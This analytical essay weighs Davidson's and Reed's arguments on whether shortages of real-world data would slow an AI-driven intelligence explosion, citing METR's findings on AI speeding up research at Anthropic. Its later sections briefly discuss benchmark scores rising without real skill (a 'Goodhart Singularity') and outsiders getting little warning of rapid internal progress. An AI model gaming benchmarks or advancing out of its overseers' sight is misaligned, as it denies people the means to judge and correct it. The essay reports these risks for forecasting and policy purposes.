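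Davidson's reply is most convincing for AI research, where the company can observe the real work directly. If a model designs poor experiments, researchers can study its mistakes and write better tests. He also argues that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. This is true of proofs and much of programming, but it does not help with an election campaign, where the only reliable check is the election.

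The other half of the fourth step is about markets, and Reed credits it to the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises. Part of what buyers want becomes known only when millions of them choose, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not contain it. Reed compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium. He plans alone for weeks, but his plans are almost useless about five minutes into a 12-hour game.

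This shows that a system leaving the data centre would lack many particular facts. A good shopkeeper who moves abroad lacks them too, but much of a shopkeeper's skill is finding them out. Reed's board game supports his view of solitary planning, but it is little evidence of how well a fast learner would play by the second round. Still, finding out what people want also takes practice, and simulated customers are much more forthcoming than real ones. Davidson expects companies to build more realistic practice tasks using the internet, paid experts and firms that already use AI. This would bring in some of the outside data that Reed considers essential.

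Lee, in Understanding AI, adds that a simulation needs the right starting conditions. In his example, a Chinese AI system planning an invasion of Taiwan would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, whether its allies have secret weapons, how good morale is, and whether the American public would support intervention. Nobody can deduce these facts from first principles, and China cannot stage practice invasions to collect them.

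Lee's other example is a rocket, which can fail because someone ordered a part that cannot stand the heat, or because engineers ignored how fuel sloshes in a tank. Engineers who knew enough to simulate such a fault would usually know enough to avoid it, so a simulator is least useful for faults nobody has thought of. It can still help a lot. If building and launching a rocket took 5,000 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal mistake, 61% of launches would succeed. A simulator that exposed nine-tenths of the mistakes would raise this to 95%, but engineers would have to find the remaining mistakes through real launches.

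Lee disputes the claim that self-play in a simulated world could take AI far beyond people. One reader replied in the comments at Understanding AI that even a superintelligence would need outside data for its simulations, and that the disagreement was over how much better those simulations would be than human ones. Davidson's case requires a system that learns quickly once it has the real facts, not an accurate simulation of Taiwan or of a rocket.

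### Trained networks and learning methods

A *learning method* is a procedure for producing skill, including the design of a network and the rule for training it, and a trained network is one product of it. Davidson thinks people confuse the two when they doubt that progress on digital tasks would carry over to real-world ones. The AlphaZero method mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is no use at Go. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved for hunting on the savannah, and people now also use it to do string theory.

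Davidson needs the ability to learn from little data to carry over from one field to another, and these examples don't show that it does. AlphaZero's method carried over between board games, all with exact rules and no hidden information. The Transformer design was reused across fields, but developers still had to supply large amounts of data from each new field, which is why robotics has a shortage of data.

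Human learning does have that ability, but it evolved in the physical world and later proved useful for abstract problems. A method developed in a data centre would have to transfer in the other direction, from abstract problems to the physical world. There is also a selection effect, because AlphaZero and the Transformer are famous because they worked in several fields, and nobody keeps a list of methods that worked on only one benchmark.

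A method can be efficient because it relies on assumptions that hold only in the field where researchers tuned it. A program usually gives the same output for the same input, so one failed test can prove that it has a fault. A method tuned on programming tasks might therefore draw firm conclusions from single trials. If it then judged a medical treatment that helps 60% of patients by trying it on one patient, it would reject the treatment 40% of the time. Researchers could guard against this by also tuning the method on noisy digital tasks, such as poker, but they might overlook some other difference between digital and real-world work.

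### Choosing a method without real tasks

Reed doubts that automated researchers could choose well between two methods of learning on the job without a varied set of real problems to try them on, which evolution had. Davidson suggests using very different digital tasks. Researchers would develop a method on coding and mathematics, then test how quickly it learned the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or a government's outdated computer systems. They would repeat this until they found a method that transferred well, and would include a few real-world tasks among the tests. A company could measure transfer and select for it, which evolution never aimed to do.

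How well this would work depends on how closely a method's performance on digital tasks tracks its performance on real ones. Suppose researchers test 1,000 candidate methods on digital tasks and keep the one that scores highest, and that both kinds of performance are normally distributed with correlation ρ. The chosen method will score about 3.2 standard deviations above average on the digital tasks, and its expected real-world performance will be 3.2ρ standard deviations above average. If ρ is 0.9, it should be among the best few of the 1,000 in the real world, but if ρ is 0.1, it should be only slightly better than a method picked at random.

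Davidson's argument requires the correlation to be high and Reed's requires it to be close to zero, but neither gives a measurement. Digital tasks are in some respects more like one another than like real work, which weakens varied digital tests as evidence. A program can restart almost any digital task instantly, record everything that happens and return a result within minutes. If every test shares these features, no test can show whether a method depends on them.

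The few real-world tasks in Davidson's plan therefore matter a great deal, because a company could use them to discover a low correlation before relying on the method. They also mean that the data centre is no longer isolated, so Davidson and Reed disagree about whether only a modest set of checks has to come from the outside world or most of the training does.

### Three phases and two slowdowns

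Forethought separates shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage because they would cause problems at different times. The first of its three phases lasts until AI matches people at AI research, which it defines as when a company could make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The second phase is the software intelligence explosion, and the third is the spread of AI through the economy.

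| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI matches human researchers | Already limits the gains from larger pretraining runs | Already limits the same gains | Developers may need new data for many parts of research work |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not a serious shortage | Harder to improve beyond the best human work | Human writing does not cover newly invented methods |
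| Spread through the economy | As much as a person learns from, or less | Can be as messy as what people learn from | Companies lack records of most jobs at first |

Davidson accepts that the first phase could take much longer if skills learned in RL environments do not generalise well. He also concedes two slowdowns within the explosion, one of which he calls the *paradigm tax*. Models learned about the Transformer from human-written tutorials and programs. A method that an AI system had just invented would have none of these, and one write-up would not be enough for a model that still needed many examples. AI could therefore match human researchers on established techniques but fall behind them on its own inventions. A company could respond by generating varied explanations of the new method, at a cost.

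The other slowdown begins when training data reaches the level of the best human work. Until then, developers can filter out bad material and buy better examples, as OpenAI reportedly did when it paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Beyond that level, nobody has better examples to sell, so models would have to produce them by thinking for longer or setting themselves harder tasks.

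Davidson would be surprised if the two slowdowns more than doubled the length of the explosion. He also argues that they would not stop it from accelerating, because they would make each step harder by roughly the same amount. If the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes half as long as the one before, all the steps together take 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months. If every step takes 50% longer, the total is 36 months and the steps still get shorter. But if the factor by which steps are slowed doubles with each step, every step takes as long as the first and progress never accelerates. The paradigm tax could grow like this if each invention built on several earlier ones that models also understood poorly.

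Davidson's conclusion covers only shortages of data. Some algorithms, including the Transformer, have an advantage only at large scale, so automated researchers limited to small experiments might overlook the best ideas. Davidson says this dependence on scale could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion, but he counts it as a shortage of computing power.

### Four months of recordings

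To show how quickly companies could collect the missing records, Davidson imagines that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. He says this would give AI 300 years' worth of experience. The sum is about right. Four months is roughly 17 weeks, so at 40 hours a week the recordings would last

1,000 × 17 × 40 = 680,000 hours

or 340 working years of 2,000 hours. Recording 1,000 different jobs would take 680 million hours, less than a tenth of the labour in Reed's thought experiment about the internet. People would also be doing these jobs anyway.

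However, four months of recordings from 1,000 people are not equivalent to one person's 340 years of experience. No recording would follow a two-year project from beginning to end. The recordings would show what people did but often not why, and they would contain few beginners' mistakes. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds RL environments, told Transformer that recordings of experts at work are likely to be too unstructured for current methods. Davidson assumes an AI that learns much better than today's, so this objection may not apply. Reed considered a more thorough version, in which every employee of the chip maker TSMC wears a camera, narrates the work and answers the AI's questions. He expects that gathering enough data would take months and that the first attempt would fail.

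Research on human experts suggests which jobs the recordings would teach. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which listed weather forecasters, accountants, test pilots and insurance analysts among the experts who perform well, and personnel selectors, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers among those who perform badly. Forecasters face similar problems every day and soon find out whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts face a new problem each time and may never find out.

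| Work | What the recordings would contain | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Many complete cases, including corrections | Some year-end work and rare frauds |
| Weather forecasting | About 85,000 shifts, with the results | The other seasons |
| Hiring | Interviews and decisions | How recruits perform years later, and how rejected candidates would have performed |
| Running a large company | Meetings, messages and some quick decisions | The results of most long-term plans |

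In hiring, even a perfect copy of 340 years of practice could reproduce the habits of people who never learned which of their choices were good. An employer could do better by matching old applications with later job performance. The records needed for this already exist because earlier employees have worked long enough for their performance to be recorded.

Some jobs have far fewer than 1,000 people doing them. Davidson suggests that AI could learn these by shadowing someone who does the job. Four months of shadowing one person gives 680 hours, which may be enough to learn the job's routine but would include few crises.

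### Delays that better learning cannot remove

Some results take a fixed time to arrive. If F is the time between a decision and its outcome, the formula for gathering examples becomes

t = F + N/(k r)

Suppose a lender wants a model to learn which borrowers will repay. Today's method needs 1 million cases, staff record 1,000 a day, and each outcome takes three years to observe. Learning then takes 2,095 days, made up of 1,000 days of recording and 1,095 days of waiting. A method that needs one-hundredth as many cases cuts the recording to ten days, but the total falls only to 1,105 days. Old loan files would remove most of the wait, as long as borrowers still behaved as they used to.

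Medicine has longer waits and fewer past records. Transformer found that people on both sides of the dispute expect such delays, and gives the example of waiting 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. A better researcher could run trials in parallel or choose more promising drugs. If a discovery took ten six-month rounds of experiments, choosing experiments well might reduce that to three, or 18 months instead of five years, but each round would still last six months. The researcher could also look for an early sign that predicts the final outcome, but somebody would have to wait for that outcome at least once to confirm that the sign was reliable.

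Chance sets another limit. Without other information, even the most capable learner needs data from hundreds of patients to distinguish a treatment that helps 60% of patients from one that helps 50%. Knowing how the treatment works in the body could reduce that number, but that knowledge would have to come from earlier experiments.

More efficient learning could remove some of the delays in developing self-driving cars, but not all of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a case study described by Transformer, argue that driving software followed a self-play path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical constraints limit how fast each version can learn. Davidson could reply that a learner as efficient as a teenager would have needed far fewer miles. That would shorten training, but proving the car safe would still take hundreds of millions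 of miles of testing because serious crashes are so rare.

Delays of this kind limit what AI can achieve in the world more than they limit its skill. A system that has designed a good drug is just as capable while the trial runs. But some skills, including much of medicine, consist of knowing how such trials turn out, and a system can't acquire them until the results are in.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

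The newest evidence is Anthropic's report that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes the "led" work as work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision. The measure is Anthropic's own, and a rising share does not show how much faster the research went.

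According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in an 11-week investigation at Anthropic that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

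Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. People can easily misjudge this, but the figure is compatible with METR's. If a twelvefold gain applied to just over half of the company's work and the rest continued at its old speed, the overall pace would rise by a factor of 1.9. Further progress would then depend heavily on the work that AI had not yet sped up.

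OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports uneven gains. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of real work at OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than forecasts based on benchmarks imply. He finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted.

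Patel, whose earlier scepticism resembled Reed's, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). He was impressed by how quickly AI advanced in mathematics, where it solves well-defined problems by persisting and by connecting ideas from different areas. He thinks this ability is even more valuable in AI research, because a company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains better models and doesn't need a theory of why. But an AI experiment is harder to check than a proof, because someone has to train a model, and results from a small model may not hold for a large one.

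These findings count against one of Reed's claims. He told Transformer that the need for data would slow the explosion itself, because AI research involves many skills that people learn only from experience, such as judging which experiments are worth running. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

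The findings are much weaker evidence of whether progress would spread beyond AI research. An index of benchmark scores would also rise faster in the Goodhart Singularity that Reed describes, and Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers. To support Davidson's central claim, a company would have to take a learning method it had developed on digital tasks, give it a modest amount of data from an unfamiliar job, and show that the people who use the work were satisfied with it.

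### Speed, warning and bargaining power

If Davidson is right, a company could compress many years of AI progress into about one. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year after that. The sceptics in Transformer's account think it could take five years, 20 or longer. Reed gives no date, but expects companies to gain skills in one line of business after another as they deploy models and persuade customers to share data. He thinks it almost certain that the world will look nothing like normal in 50 years.

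Outsiders would get more warning if Reed is right, because they would encounter each new skill as companies deployed it and learned from the results. But this would not apply to every dangerous skill. Hacking is done on computers, and Forethought lists it among the skills closest to AI research, so a company's models could become much better at it before any customer noticed.

Davidson thinks the public could learn of an explosion late. TheZvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration became clear when METR included unreleased models. Even then, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.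 McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

Formal warning systems can also be late. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Reed suspects that policymakers pay too much attention to what companies do with AI internally, but if Davidson is right, they have few other places to look for warnings.

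The two views also differ on who would gain power. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, argue that an explosion driven by software alone would probably concentrate power in one country or company, while one that also required advances in chips and factories would spread it across many countries and industries. Reed similarly thinks that organisations outside the AI companies have far more power than they realise if they hold real-world data, especially in Europe with its long industrial history. He gives Ukraine as an example of a country already using that power.

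Davidson takes seriously the possibility that firms will refuse to share their data. Their records often set them apart from competitors, and AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. He expects many firms to sell eventually, either at a very high price or under exclusive agreements in which the trained model works only for them. Some may still refuse because they distrust the AI company, because their employees resist being replaced, or because they hope for a better offer. But once one firm in an industry had automated its work, its competitors would find it hard to keep refusing.

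Sample efficiency also affects this bargaining. In an occupation with a million workers, the 1,000 people in Davidson's example are 0.1% of the total, so a developer could approach many employers and accept the cheapest offer. If its method needed 100 times as much data, the developer would have to record a tenth of the occupation, and the largest employers could demand much more. A firm with unique records, such as TSMC, would be in a strong position in either case.
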